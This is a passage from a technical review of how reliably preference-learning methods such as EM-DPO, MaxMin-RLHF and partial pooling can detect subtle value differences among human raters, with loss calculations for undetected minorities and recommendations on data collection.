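For subtle differences, computing time is rarely the main obstacle. Even exact K-means can place raters better than chance only if the squared separation is at least of order log K. If the constant is set to 1, this means a separation of about 0.7 logits for ten groups and twenty answers per rater. Below that threshold, detection and estimation may still be possible, but raters can't be assigned to groups better than chance.

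### EM-DPO

Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, EM-DPO, trains one model for each group and weights each user's answers by the probability that the user belongs to that group. As written, the algorithm starts with identical copies of one model. Exact fitting would never separate these copies, so the experiments start from groups found by another clustering method.

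The first experiment simulated users with three personality types, who chose phrases that suited them. Types 1 and 2 had exactly opposite values and each made up 30% of users. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases. The table shows how often the best model for each type correctly predicted that type's choices.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
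| EM-DPO, three phrases | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One pooled model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

With two phrases, EM-DPO barely beat guessing for the two opposite types. This is expected, because opposite preferences can cancel when each rater gives only one answer. If each figure comes from the 256 evaluation examples listed in the paper's settings, the best of four randomly guessing models would score about 53%. Offering three phrases improved the results for both opposite types, but the pooled model still did better than either version of EM-DPO for type 3.

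The built-in differences were very large, with weights up to 3. If one phrase showed a trait and the other was neutral, type 1 could choose the first phrase 95% of the time and type 2 only 5%. At r = 0.1, those rates would be 52.5% and 47.5%. EM-DPO ran for only five rounds, far too few to detect a subtle difference.

The second experiment used opinion polls from four countries to simulate 1,500 users. Each user answered 32 questions, with answer probabilities taken from their country's poll results. The rejected answer in each comparison was a random alternative.

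| Training | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, true countries known | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |
| EM-DPO | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| One pooled model | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |

EM-DPO was more accurate than the pooled model for two countries and less accurate for the other two. Its reward margins, which measure how strongly a model favours the chosen answer, were higher for all four. However, a model's margins can rise because it has become more confident, without any gain in accuracy.

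Knowing every user's country raised average accuracy by only about one point, so this experiment could show little about whether the clustering worked. The separation depended on the polls and varied by question, so the experiment also does not show the smallest difference EM-DPO can find.

### SharedRep-RLHF and MiCRo

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examine a max-min method, which trains a separate reward model for each group and then improves the language model for whichever group is worst off. They repeated an experiment on film reviews in which the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. The minority needed to supply roughly 20% of the data before its results approached the majority's. A group with 1% of the data has a twentieth as many examples as one with 20%, so the error in its reward model is about 4.5 times larger.

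SharedRep-RLHF, an alternative to the max-min method, learns features from everyone's data and gives each group its own weights on them. In a second film-review experiment, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted a mixture of short and positive ones. With a 1% minority, the minority's average score was 0.59 under the max-min method and 0.69 under SharedRep-RLHF, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true preferences.

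On mathematics problems, the new method did better for minorities of up to 10%, but the max-min method did better at 15% and 20%. The max-min method's minority score was higher at 1% than at 5%, which suggests the results vary considerably between training runs.

These experiments don't test clustering, because the developer knew each rater's group. They don't test subtle differences either. Simulated raters always chose the response with the higher score for their group, so members of the same group never disagreed. The 20% figure shows how hard it can be to serve a small group even after a developer has identified it.

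*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models, called heads, on top of one language model. A router sets the weight of each head based on the prompt. In the main experiments, the groups were qualities of a response, such as clarity or humour, rather than groups of people. For each quality, the researchers labelled the response with the higher rating as preferred, then mixed the comparisons in the training data without marking which quality each one concerned.

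The heads differed widely. On RPR, one of the two data sets, one head matched 9% of the clarity labels and another matched all of them. Choosing the best head for each quality gave an average accuracy of 92%, compared with 66% for a single reward model. Some of that gain comes from choosing among ten heads on the same test data used to measure accuracy, which has only 53 to 104 comparisons per quality.

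MiCRo's training treats each comparison separately, as if every rater answered only once. It can therefore learn from large conflicts between qualities, but not from a subtle difference between people that appears only when each person's answers are linked.

### How clustering finds groups that do not exist

An analyst who looks for two groups of raters will usually find them, even if the raters don't differ. Suppose every rater chooses the cautious response half the time, and each gives twenty answers. If the analyst splits the raters in half by how many cautious choices they made, the two groups will have chosen caution 59% and 41% of the time on average. A significance test on the same answers would find a large difference, but in new answers both groups would average 50%.

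The spectral method has the same problem. In the earlier example of 84,000 raters with twenty answers each and 100 dimensions, the leading eigenvalue suggests two groups with r of about 0.12 even if all raters are alike. The estimate is about the same if there really are two groups at r = 0.1, because noise inflates it. The size of the difference a method returns is therefore not evidence that the difference is real.

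Choosing the number of groups by performance doesn't solve this. Chidambaram and colleagues' tuning procedure chose four groups for personality data that had three types. Shen and colleagues found that extra heads did little harm to their best results, and they suggest removing heads whose predictions are nearly the same on held-out data. But a developer who treats each head as a group of people would count groups that don't exist.

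A permutation test shows what a method returns when there are no lasting differences between raters. If several people judged each pair of responses, the analyst shuffles the answers to each pair among those people. This keeps the overall result for every pair but breaks the link between a person's answers to different pairs. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times, each time rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of the number of groups. If the real data give a larger leading eigenvalue than any of 19 shuffles, the p-value is 5%. In the example with 84,000 raters, this test, with a 10% false-alarm rate, would detect the real groups about nine times in ten.

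If only one person judged each pair, the analyst cannot shuffle answers between raters within a pair, but can keep each rater's pairs and simulate new answers from the pooled model. Errors in that model can then look like differences between raters.

Another check is to learn the groups from some raters and test them on held-out raters. The analyst uses half of each held-out rater's answers to place that rater in a group, then predicts the other half. If the groups really differ, these predictions should be more accurate than a pooled model's, but the gain is tiny when the differences are subtle. With r = 0.1, ten answers for placing each rater and choices that are even on average, perfect knowledge of both groups raises accuracy only from 50% to 50.25%. Detecting that gain with 10% error rates takes about 260,000 held-out answers, so a failed check on a few thousand answers is only weak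 evidence against subtle differences.

As with the earlier tests, passing either check does not rule out a smooth spread of values. To test for a smooth spread, the analyst can simulate raters whose values follow a bell curve with the same variance and see whether the method finds equally convincing groups among them.

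## What an undetectable difference costs the people who hold it

A developer who searches for groups of raters and finds none may still have missed a difference that matters. In one calculation, neither of two equal groups loses much if they differ slightly on every prompt and training keeps the model close to its starting point. But a small minority can lose far more, and so can people whose disagreement appears on only a few prompts.

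### The cost of training on the average

Developers usually train a model to maximize its reward minus b times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model (*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, 2026). The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/b), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose the score comes from the mean value vector, and one group's value vector lies at distance r from it. The group's loss is the penalized reward it would get from its own best policy, minus what it gets from the mean policy. Substituting the formula for the policies gives

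loss = b × KL(mean policy, group's best policy)

When r is small relative to b, this divergence is the variance of the group's disagreement with the mean score, across the model's responses, divided by 2b². The detection threshold took the difference between two responses to have variance 1 along the dividing direction. If the two responses are independent draws from the mean policy, a single response has variance 1/2. The disagreement then has variance r²/2, and

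**loss ≈ r²/(4b)**

This calculation covers a simplified case and is not a published theorem. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general bound that also grows with the square of the error in the reward. For this case, the bound is r²/(2b), twice the figure above, because it also covers larger differences.

When a model is trained on the average of two groups' values, each group loses about 0.018 logits at PRISM's detection threshold of r = 0.27, with b = 1. A response better by that amount would win 50.5% of comparisons. If the model were trained on one group's values instead, the other group would lose 0.073 logits, so the average is the better compromise.

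Combining this formula with the detection threshold gives the largest loss that could go unnoticed in an even split:

√( d / (n · m(m − 1)) ) / b

Halving this loss takes four times as many raters.

The loss grows as b shrinks, and b may change during training. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that developers often adjust the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Suppose the features follow a bell curve, the average preference is worth 1 logit on a typical pair, and the target divergence is 10. Then b is about 0.16, and the loss at r = 0.27 rises to 0.115 logits.

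Small losses can also add up over many users. If b is again 1 and the dividing direction is unrelated to the average preference, members of a group would prefer a response from their own best policy to one from the mean policy about 50.9% of the time. If 100 million members each receive ten responses a day, the mean policy's responses would lose about 18 million more of these comparisons than they win each day. Whether these small losses together amount to a serious one is a moral question.

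### Small minorities lose more

When one group is smaller, the mean value vector lies closer to the majority. If the minority has share e and the groups are separated by D, each minority member loses (1 − e)²D²/(4b) and each majority member loses e²D²/(4b). The table applies these formulas to the smallest separations that any test could detect in PRISM, with ten dimensions, one choice per conversation and b = 1.

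| Minority share | Separation at the limit | Loss per minority member | Loss per majority member | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.073 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 5% | 1.24 | 0.35 | 0.001 | 0.018 |

The last column is constant because the average loss and the detection threshold both depend on e(1 − e)D², the variance of raters' values. The detection limit therefore caps the average loss over all raters but not the loss to any one group. Members of an undetected 5% minority can lose 19 times as much as members of an undetected group that makes up half the raters. A response better by 0.35 logits would win 59% of comparisons, which users might well notice.

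### When the model always picks the top response

Some policies choose the response with the highest score. If two responses are nearly tied for the average rater, a slight difference in values can decide which one a group prefers. If the policy chooses the other one, the group loses up to r on a typical pair, or 0.27 logits in the PRISM example.

The average loss depends on how common near-ties are. Suppose the average rater's logit is normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the groups' disagreement. With r = 0.27, the policy chooses against a given group on about 8% of pairs. The group's loss averages 0.17 logits on those pairs and 0.014 over all pairs. If every pair were a near-tie, the policy would choose against the group half the time, and the average loss would be 0.11 logits.

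Hu, Kallus and Uehara (2021), in *Fast Rates for the Regret of Offline Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the same effect for errors in estimated values. They assume that the share of situations in which the best option wins by less than δ is at most of order δ^α. If the values are off by r, the loss is then of order r^(1+α). With no restriction on near-ties, α is 0 and the loss is of order r. They prove that α is 1, which makes the loss of order r², when values are linear in features that vary smoothly. They expect this to be typical when situations vary continuously.

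In the simulation, the loss fell roughly as 1/n with n observations, whereas earlier theory had guaranteed only 1/√n. Since estimation errors shrink as 1/√n, this matches a loss of order r², the square of the error. The result concerns estimation errors, but the same reasoning applies when the "error" is the gap between one group's values and the mean.

Under a policy that always picks the top response, a difference in values harms no one if everyone still agrees on the best response. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares agreement in several data sets. In data on kidney allocation and on a food-rescue charity, people mostly agreed on the direction of a preference and disagreed on its strength. In Community Alignment and in Moral Machine, a collection of judgements on driving dilemmas, many people favoured each side. The policy is much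 more likely to go against someone's wishes in these last two data sets.

### Large differences on rare prompts

The separation r used so far is an average over all prompts, so it can be small even when the groups differ greatly on a few of them. Because r² is an average of squares, a difference confined to 1% of prompts can be ten times the overall r on those prompts. The table assumes two equal groups with an overall r of 0.27, in a data set of 1,500 raters who give five comparisons each.

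| Share of prompts that divide the groups | Distance from the mean on those prompts | How often each group chooses A on a typical pair | Expected pairs of answers from the same rater on those prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.27 | 57% and 43% | 15,000 |
| 10% | 0.85 | 70% and 30% | 150 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 94% and 6% | 1.5 |

In the last row, the groups make nearly opposite choices, but the data set contains only about 75 answers to the prompts that divide them. Almost all of those answers come from different people, so the two groups cancel out in the total. The 1.5 pairs of answers from the same person are too few for any test. If the formula still holds for such a large difference, as it does when features follow a bell curve, each group loses about 1.8 logits on these prompts with b = 1. The average loss over all prompts is still 0.018 logits.

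The same difference would be easy to detect if the developer knew which pairs reveal it. Nine raters would be enough to tell this split from random choice with 10% error rates, if each judged one such pair twice without remembering their first answer.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, gives a lower bound for a related problem. Two possible worlds differ only on a share α of prompts, where answers favour a response by ε in one world and disfavour it by ε in the other. Let γ be the average loss, over all prompts, from using the policy meant for the wrong world. After n answers on randomly drawn prompts, any method's expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

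(γ/4) e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε atanh(2ε)

If the worlds differ on 1% of prompts and ε is 5 percentage points, 5,000 answers still leave a loss of at least 9% of γ. An analyst who can recognise the prompts on which the worlds differ needs about 460 answers on them to bring the expected loss down to 10% of γ. Finding that many would take about 46,000 randomly drawn prompts. A developer who wrote the prompts deliberately would avoid most of this sampling.

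Gaikwad also shows that stronger optimization can shift a system towards the disputed prompts if the reward model scores them above average. This shift could happen when the system influences what users ask next, but not when training uses a fixed set of prompts.

Some evidence suggests that real disagreement concentrates in this way. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) examined the 50 responses on which raters of Arabic cultural appropriateness disagreed most. Fourteen concerned politics or sect, ten religion, nine family, nine prohibited conduct and five gender roles. But choosing the most extreme disagreements also selects for mistakes. One response, to a question about when a daughter may live with her boyfriend, received scores of 1, 1 and 5, which the paper attributes to annotator error.

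### Beyond the rated responses

The loss formula measures disagreement on responses like those raters compared, but training can move the model towards responses they rarely or never saw. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the aim as moving the model enough to improve it without leaving the region where the reward model is reliable.

Zhao and colleagues measure this risk with a coverage coefficient, the ratio of the largest squared error on any response to the average squared error over the starting model's responses. With d features and the best possible coverage, this ratio is of order d. If it equals d, a difference of r = 0.27 on rated responses could reach 0.6 logits on some other response when d is 10, and 5.3 logits when d is 768.

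Real coverage is probably worse. Zhang and colleagues found when building Community Alignment that the responses offered to raters are often too alike to show how people differ, so people's values can differ greatly even when r is small. The loss formula also takes the starting model as given. If that model almost never writes the kind of response a group wants, the group's own best policy will rarely write it either, so the formula does not count its absence as a loss.

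The penalty offers little protection against extreme reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that it is not a solution when these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are relatively common. With b = 1, raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 logits to the penalty. The gain in reward makes up for this if the reward model scores the response about 8 logits above the rest, even if that score is wrong for everyone or right only for the majority.

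### The bound in MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, give a lower bound on a group's loss under a single reward model, which they call an impossibility result:

loss ≥ λ/(64b²L) × ε(1 − η)/D²

Here η is the group's share of the population. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. D is an upper limit on the length of a response's feature vector (above, D was the separation). λ measures how well the features cover their least-covered direction, and L is one divided by the smallest probability the policy gives any response.

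The proof first shows that the group's value vector lies at least ε(1 − η)/(4D) from the pooled one, and then that the loss is at least λ/(4b²L) times the square of that distance. Together these steps give a bound proportional to ε²(1 − η)², but the theorem omits the squares. In another version of the paper, diversity is similarly unsquared in the theorem but squared at the end of the proof.

The unsquared bound shrinks in proportion to the difference between the groups, while the actual loss shrinks in proportion to the square of that difference, so the bound would exceed the loss when the difference is small enough. With the squares restored, halving the difference divides the bound by four, in line with r²/(4b).

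The corrected bound is also very small. For two equal groups that choose A 57% and 43% of the time, ε is 0.134. With one prompt, ten features and b = 1, the bound is at most 0.000007 logits, compared with an estimated loss of 0.018. The theorem therefore shows that one reward model cannot fit two different groups perfectly, but not that a slight difference causes a noticeable loss.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments use much larger differences. In the film-review experiment that Mukherjee and colleagues later repeated, the model trained on everyone's choices wrote positive reviews, but not the short ones the minority wanted. In another experiment, one group wanted answers a schoolchild could understand and the other wanted answers only a specialist could.

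The max-min remedy first assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best fits that rater's answers. If the groups are undetectable, this step will mostly sort raters by noise. Even with the right groups, training for the worse-off group does not help when the mean policy already serves both equally well, because no other single policy can raise the lower of the two results. Only a separate policy for each group could recover the loss.

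Deciding which group is worst off is a further problem, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group the method treats as worst off.

### Can a small difference in ratings reflect a deep difference in values?

People with very different moral or religious beliefs can agree on how to fix a spreadsheet or summarize an article. If most prompts are of this kind, their ratings will differ only slightly. Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each rater. Someone who finds response B slightly awkward and someone who would be harmed by it may both choose A every time.

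*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) makes the same point formally. As choices become more reliable, they reveal less about how strong a preference is, and perfectly reliable choices reveal nothing about it. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, a method that gave everyone the same mix did badly for some groups. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix would have scored 28% higher on average. A method that used group membership reduced this gap to 8%. These differences were large enough to measure, but they show that a policy can suit a population and still serve part of it poorly.

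Raters can also hold stable, conflicting standards that overall agreement statistics do not reveal. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that seven annotators agreed barely more than chance. Yet six of them made overall choices that closely followed their judgment of at least one specific quality, and those qualities differed from person to person. The paper takes this as a sign that they weighted the qualities differently. But an annotator who picked a favourite at random and then marked it higher on everything would show the same consistency, and seven people are too few to identify groups.

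A difference of 0.27 logits could come from a mild preference for shorter sentences, a different reading of "helpful", or raters answering without a real opinion. For most small differences, these explanations seem more likely than a clash of moral outlooks. A developer can't tell the cause from the size of the difference, so they have to look at which prompts produce it and ask raters for their reasons.

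*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) studied expert ratings of AI responses about mental health. It attributes the experts' disagreement to different clinical philosophies and argues that averaging the ratings cannot resolve it. The average of two experts' scores may favour a response that neither would give to a patient.

### Do people with undetected differences have a claim to representation?

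One practical argument against such a claim is that nobody can say who the people are or what they want, so a developer who tries to serve them may mistake noise for a group. The pooled model already includes their answers, and the expected loss in an even split is tiny. The developer might do more good by spending resources on larger disagreements that are already visible.

Whether a difference is detectable depends partly on what data the developer collects. HelpSteer2's records do not show which answers came from the same rater, so almost any disagreement between unlabelled groups could go undetected. People can be badly served even if no one has measured it. If undetectable differences did not matter, a developer could escape responsibility for a group by collecting less data about it.

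Raters can more easily defend a claim to be counted than a claim to a separate policy, but some methods don't even count everyone equally. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), on training image generators, treats minority annotations as a harmful influence and gives them less weight. This helps if those annotations are mistakes. But raters with unusual, sincere values also disagree with most other annotators, and the same rule would reduce their influence.

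A separate policy is harder to justify for a loss of 0.018 logits spread evenly over ordinary prompts, particularly when no one can tell who should receive the policy. The case is much stronger if a 5% minority might be losing 0.35 logits, or if the whole difference might fall on questions about suicide or religion. People who could be in that position can reasonably claim that the developer should at least ask enough of them, on the prompts where the difference would matter, to find out whether they are.

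## What to do when disagreement falls below the limit

When a search for groups of raters with different values finds none, the developer should first state how large a difference the search could have missed. That figure helps the developer judge whether better data are worth buying. Some disagreement may stay hidden even with better data, and the developer has to choose how the model treats the people who might disagree.

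### Reporting a limit instead of "no disagreement"

For PRISM, with one choice per conversation and ten dimensions, the threshold is r ≈ 0.27. The working test described earlier can reliably detect an r of about 0.40, 1.5 times the threshold. If this test finds nothing, the developer can report "no even split with r above 0.40 on these ten features" and state that the test has a 10% chance of missing a split of exactly that size. The same result would not rule out a 5% minority that differs from the other raters by about 1.9 logits, so the developer should also report a figure for small groups.

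Drug researchers have long used equivalence tests to make claims of this kind. An ordinary significance test assumes there is no difference and is used to find evidence against that assumption. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) warn in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that a non-significant result may mean only that the sample was too small or the data too variable. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is at least as large as some bound, and checks whether the data show it is smaller. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the bounds on either side of zero, the analyst can reject a difference that large at the 5% level. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) provides a spreadsheet and software for the calculations.

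Suppose 51% of raters in one country and 50% in another choose the cautious response, and each rater answers once. The developer has decided in advance that a difference below 2.5 percentage points, or about 0.1 logits, does not matter.

| Answers per country | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | −1.6 to 3.6 | Inconclusive |
| 10,000 | −0.2 to 2.2 | No difference large enough to matter |
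| 50,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 | A real difference, but too small to matter |

For cases with no natural bound, *B-Value and Empirical Equivalence Bound* (2019) proposes reporting the smallest bound at which the test would conclude equivalence. In the table these bounds are 3.6, 2.2 and 1.5 points, so each result can be reported as "no difference larger than" a single number. But a developer who sees that number before deciding how large a difference matters can make any result look reassuring.

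For recorded groups, *Can we disregard the whole model?* (Campbell and Lakens, 2019) gives a one-sided test of whether the groups explain less than a chosen share of the variance in people's scores. With 600 raters in 30 groups and one score each, an analyst would have about a 90% chance of ruling out a share of 5% or more if the groups explained nothing. For unlabelled groups, r cannot be negative, so the analyst needs only an upper bound. To find it, the analyst can simulate data with a split of size r, run the same search, and raise r until 95% of the simulated searches return a larger leading eigenvalue than the real one did. The real data then rule out splits of that size or larger at the 5% level.

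Tomek and colleagues give no universal rule for choosing the bound, because the right choice depends on how people will use the result. The loss formula is a starting point. If b is 1 and the developer regards a loss of 0.01 logits per person as negligible, an even split matters only above r = 0.2. Ruling out a split that large with ten dimensions takes about 1,300 raters giving twenty answers each.

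### Which improvements to buy first

Keeping a code for each rater comes first. In HH, codes would bring the limit down to about 0.03 without a single new answer.

The next step is to choose pairs whose responses differ more along the dividing direction, because doubling that difference halves the smallest detectable r. Liu and colleagues explain that a comparison is most informative when the responses have very different features but the choice is still close to even. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, turn this idea into a method for choosing which pairs to label before collecting any answers. Their method would avoid pairing two excellent responses that are nearly alike, because the result teaches little. However, it assumes that all raters share one value vector. To find disagreement, the developer also needs each rater to face the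 same trade-off several times, because the evidence is the consistency of one person's answers.

Past disagreement is a poor guide to where raters' values differ. *Diverging Preferences* sorts the causes of disagreement into ten categories and finds that most cases come from factors such as underspecified tasks or response style. A developer who reused the prompts with the most disagreement might therefore end up with mostly vague ones. A better approach would be to start from topics such as religion or family duty and write responses that differ on one value but match in length and quality.

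The third-best option is to collect more comparisons from each rater. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the smallest detectable r is inversely proportional to the fourth root of m − 1, where m is the number of comparisons per rater. Increasing m from five to twenty therefore lowers the smallest detectable r by about a third.

Repeated pairs and a "no preference" button do less to lower the limit, but they help the developer interpret disagreement above it. The button also lets people answer when they are torn. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question the usual assumption that people can always answer decisively, since one person may hold conflicting priorities.

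Offering raters three responses is the last option to try when differences are subtle. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this can reveal opposed groups even in anonymous data, but the earlier example needed 1.2 million choices at 0.1 logits per step.

### A redesign at constant cost

The next table keeps the total at 7,500 answers, about the size of PRISM with one choice per conversation, and assumes ten dimensions.

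| Design | Raters | Different pairs per rater | Threshold r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without rater codes | 1,500 | 5 | none |
| Original, with rater codes | 1,500 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Fewer raters, more answers each | 375 | 20 | 0.18 |
| The same, with one answer in twenty spent on a repeat | 375 | 19 | 0.19 |
| The same, with pairs that differ twice as much along the dividing direction | 375 | 19 | 0.09 |

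Lowering the threshold from 0.27 to 0.09 by recruitment alone, with five ordinary pairs per rater, would take about 103,000 raters. With b = 1, the redesign also cuts the loss that an even split at the threshold would cause from 0.018 logits to about 0.002. The 375 repeats barely raise the threshold, and they can be used to estimate, to within two or three percentage points, how often raters repeat their choices. A sample of 375 raters would almost certainly include at least ten members of a 5% minority.

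The last row is the least certain, because the developer has to guess which values divide people. If the guess is wrong, the new pairs may differ less along the true dividing direction than the old ones, and the limit gets worse. Keeping perhaps half the pairs ordinary would protect against this.

### Cost, privacy and tired raters

Most of these steps add little cost. Codes are nearly free, and using fewer raters reduces recruitment costs. If recruiting a rater costs as much as five comparisons, the original budget would pay for 600 raters with twenty answers each, and the threshold for ordinary pairs would fall to 0.16.

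*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes a different way to save money, which is to buy human labels for preferences that the model captures poorly or that the developer considers especially important, and use AI labels for the rest. Using the human labels to correct bias in the AI labels improved results for the worst-served cases. But AI labels contain no information about how one person answers from one question to the next, so they do not lower r.

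Privacy is a more serious concern. A random code can replace a rater's name, but twenty linked answers about religion and family may still identify someone. The spectral method needs only the average d × d table, so a developer could run the search and its checks, publish the table, and then delete the codes, but outside researchers could not then repeat the permutation tests. The developer might instead give a few researchers supervised access to the linked answers.

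Longer sessions may also make raters careless. By the threshold formula, moving from five answers per rater to twenty, with the total number of answers fixed, makes the data 4.75 times as informative. If nobody answered at random before, this gain would disappear once 32% of answers became random. Fatigue can also create a false difference, because a tired rater who starts picking the shorter response looks like someone who values brevity. Spreading the questions over several sessions, in random order, reduces both problems.

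### One policy for average utility

When differences among raters are too small to detect, the model still has to answer everyone. The simplest aim is to maximise average utility, the mean of how much each rater values a response. A model trained on pooled preferences only approximates this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that direct preference optimization, given enough data, ranks responses by their chance of beating a random alternative, a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives the developer included.

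In one of their examples, half the people score three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. But when the third response's share of the alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, the pooled model switches from the second response to the first. Using opinion polls, they estimate that changing the mix of alternatives could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions.

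More anonymous answers would not solve this problem. In the earlier example where a 30% minority's strong preference for B outweighs the majority's preference for A, A still wins 52.6% of comparisons. The data would look the same if every rater preferred A by 0.1 logits. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn the average ranking without some information about who answered. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang study how badly standard methods can serve even the average user in the worst case.

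Pairs of labels from the same person allow a partial correction. If σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and σ″ its curvature, the pooled probability of choosing A is approximately

σ(mean) + ½ σ″(mean) × variance

where the mean and variance are those of raters' logits on that pair. Let p be the pooled probability and J the probability that one rater would choose A both times if asked twice. Then J − p² is the variance of raters' choice probabilities, and dividing it by the squared slope of the curve gives the approximate variance of their logits. Shirali and colleagues estimate J by training a model on two answers from each person, which may concern different prompts. The correction is therefore only as good as that model's predictions about repeats it may never have seen.

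The correction hardly matters when differences are small. At r = 0.27, it changes the choice probability by at most 0.35 percentage points, so an ordinary pooled model is already close to average utility. The correction is larger when a few people care a great deal, but the approximation is also less accurate in that case.

Shirali and colleagues tested paired labels only in a small artificial environment, where the correction moved the policy towards the best one. Their language-model experiment used richer data, with labels from three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the average on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. They also prove that, with more than three types, any direct training objective that reliably finds the best average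 policy must discard every case of disagreement. Training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores keeps those cases, but the developer must be able to identify the types.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a way to aim for average utility without rater codes. Ordinary training matches choice probabilities, which gives less weight to raters who choose confidently. The sign estimator instead fits scores to predict the winner of as many comparisons as possible, ignoring the margin.

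This works if raters' values are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility. But the error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators.

In a simulation testing the sign estimator, GPT-4o-mini played 200 people, using summaries of real people's survey answers. The estimator cut the angle between the estimated and true average value vectors from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the average preference from about 12% of pairs to 8%. It is encouraging that the estimator helped even though the simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, but the result is not direct evidence about human raters.

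The method fails in the example of the 30% minority, where it chooses A because A wins most comparisons. A small minority with strong views breaks the symmetry in the same way, and its members could lose the most if the difference goes undetected.

### Partial pooling

A developer who has rater codes can move each person's estimate part of the way from the pooled value towards that person's own answers:

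estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × pooled estimate

ω = variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the rater's own estimate)

Suppose raters differ on one feature with standard deviation r = 0.1, so the variance between them is 0.01. Twenty near-even comparisons from one rater leave a sampling variance of about 0.2, so ω, the weight on that rater's own estimate, is about 5%. With 400 comparisons, ω rises to 50%. This weighting is sensible for differences near the limit because it doesn't require sorting raters into groups, and weak evidence changes the estimates only a little.

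*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the formula to PRISM's scores out of 100. A pooled reward model first scores each response, and the method then fits a line relating each rater's scores to the model's. The slope reflects how strongly the rater's scores respond to the model's, and the offset reflects how generous the rater is overall. The method pulls both towards the population average. For 1,394 raters, the typical error in predicting new scores was 25.5 points with one shared line, 23.7 with separate unadjusted lines, and 23.3 with separate lines pulled towards the average, a reduction of 8.58% from the shared line.

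Most of this gain probably has little to do with values. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, and that kind of gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores so that they carried no information. The method learns mainly that some people give higher scores than others. It also leaves the accuracy of predicted choices at 68.3%, because rescaling scores along a rising line never changes which of two responses scores higher. On MultiPref, where the answers are ordered choices rather than scores, the error fell by only 0.47%.

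Partial pooling has a drawback for unusual people with few answers, because it pulls their estimates hardest towards the average. Raj found that it improved predictions for 71.9% of raters and worsened them for 28.1%, and recommends a separate check on minority raters. The method started to beat the shared line at five ratings per person and did worse at about three. A new user who has given no ratings gets the pooled model.

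### Protecting the worst-off group

Worst-group methods such as MaxMin-RLHF are appealing when a small minority might be losing a great deal, but Shirali and colleagues prove that choices alone do not determine a max-min ranking. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimize the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is how much lower it scores the deployed policy than its own best policy, so adding a constant to all its scores does not change its regret.

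Regret still requires real groups. Take a suspected 5% minority that differs from everyone else by 1.24 logits, with b = 1. The policy that equalizes regret lies halfway between the two groups, and the loss formula gives these results:

| Policy | Loss per minority member | Loss per majority member | Loss per person if the minority does not exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.35 | 0.001 | at most 0.001 |
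| Smallest worst-group regret | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the group is real, its members gain 0.25 logits each and everyone else loses about 0.10. If clustering has produced the group from noise, everyone loses, and the loss grows as noise inflates the apparent separation.

Aouad and colleagues ran the clustering step from MaxMin-RLHF on their simulated people and used the result to estimate average utility. Clustering people into two groups worked better than ordinary pooling, but performance worsened with three or five groups.

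A worst-group objective is much easier to defend for groups the developer has recorded. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) keeps a separate estimate for each recorded party and accounts for each estimate's statistical uncertainty when choosing a policy. The developer can then see how much of a group's apparent disadvantage might come from too little data.

### Letting users say what they want

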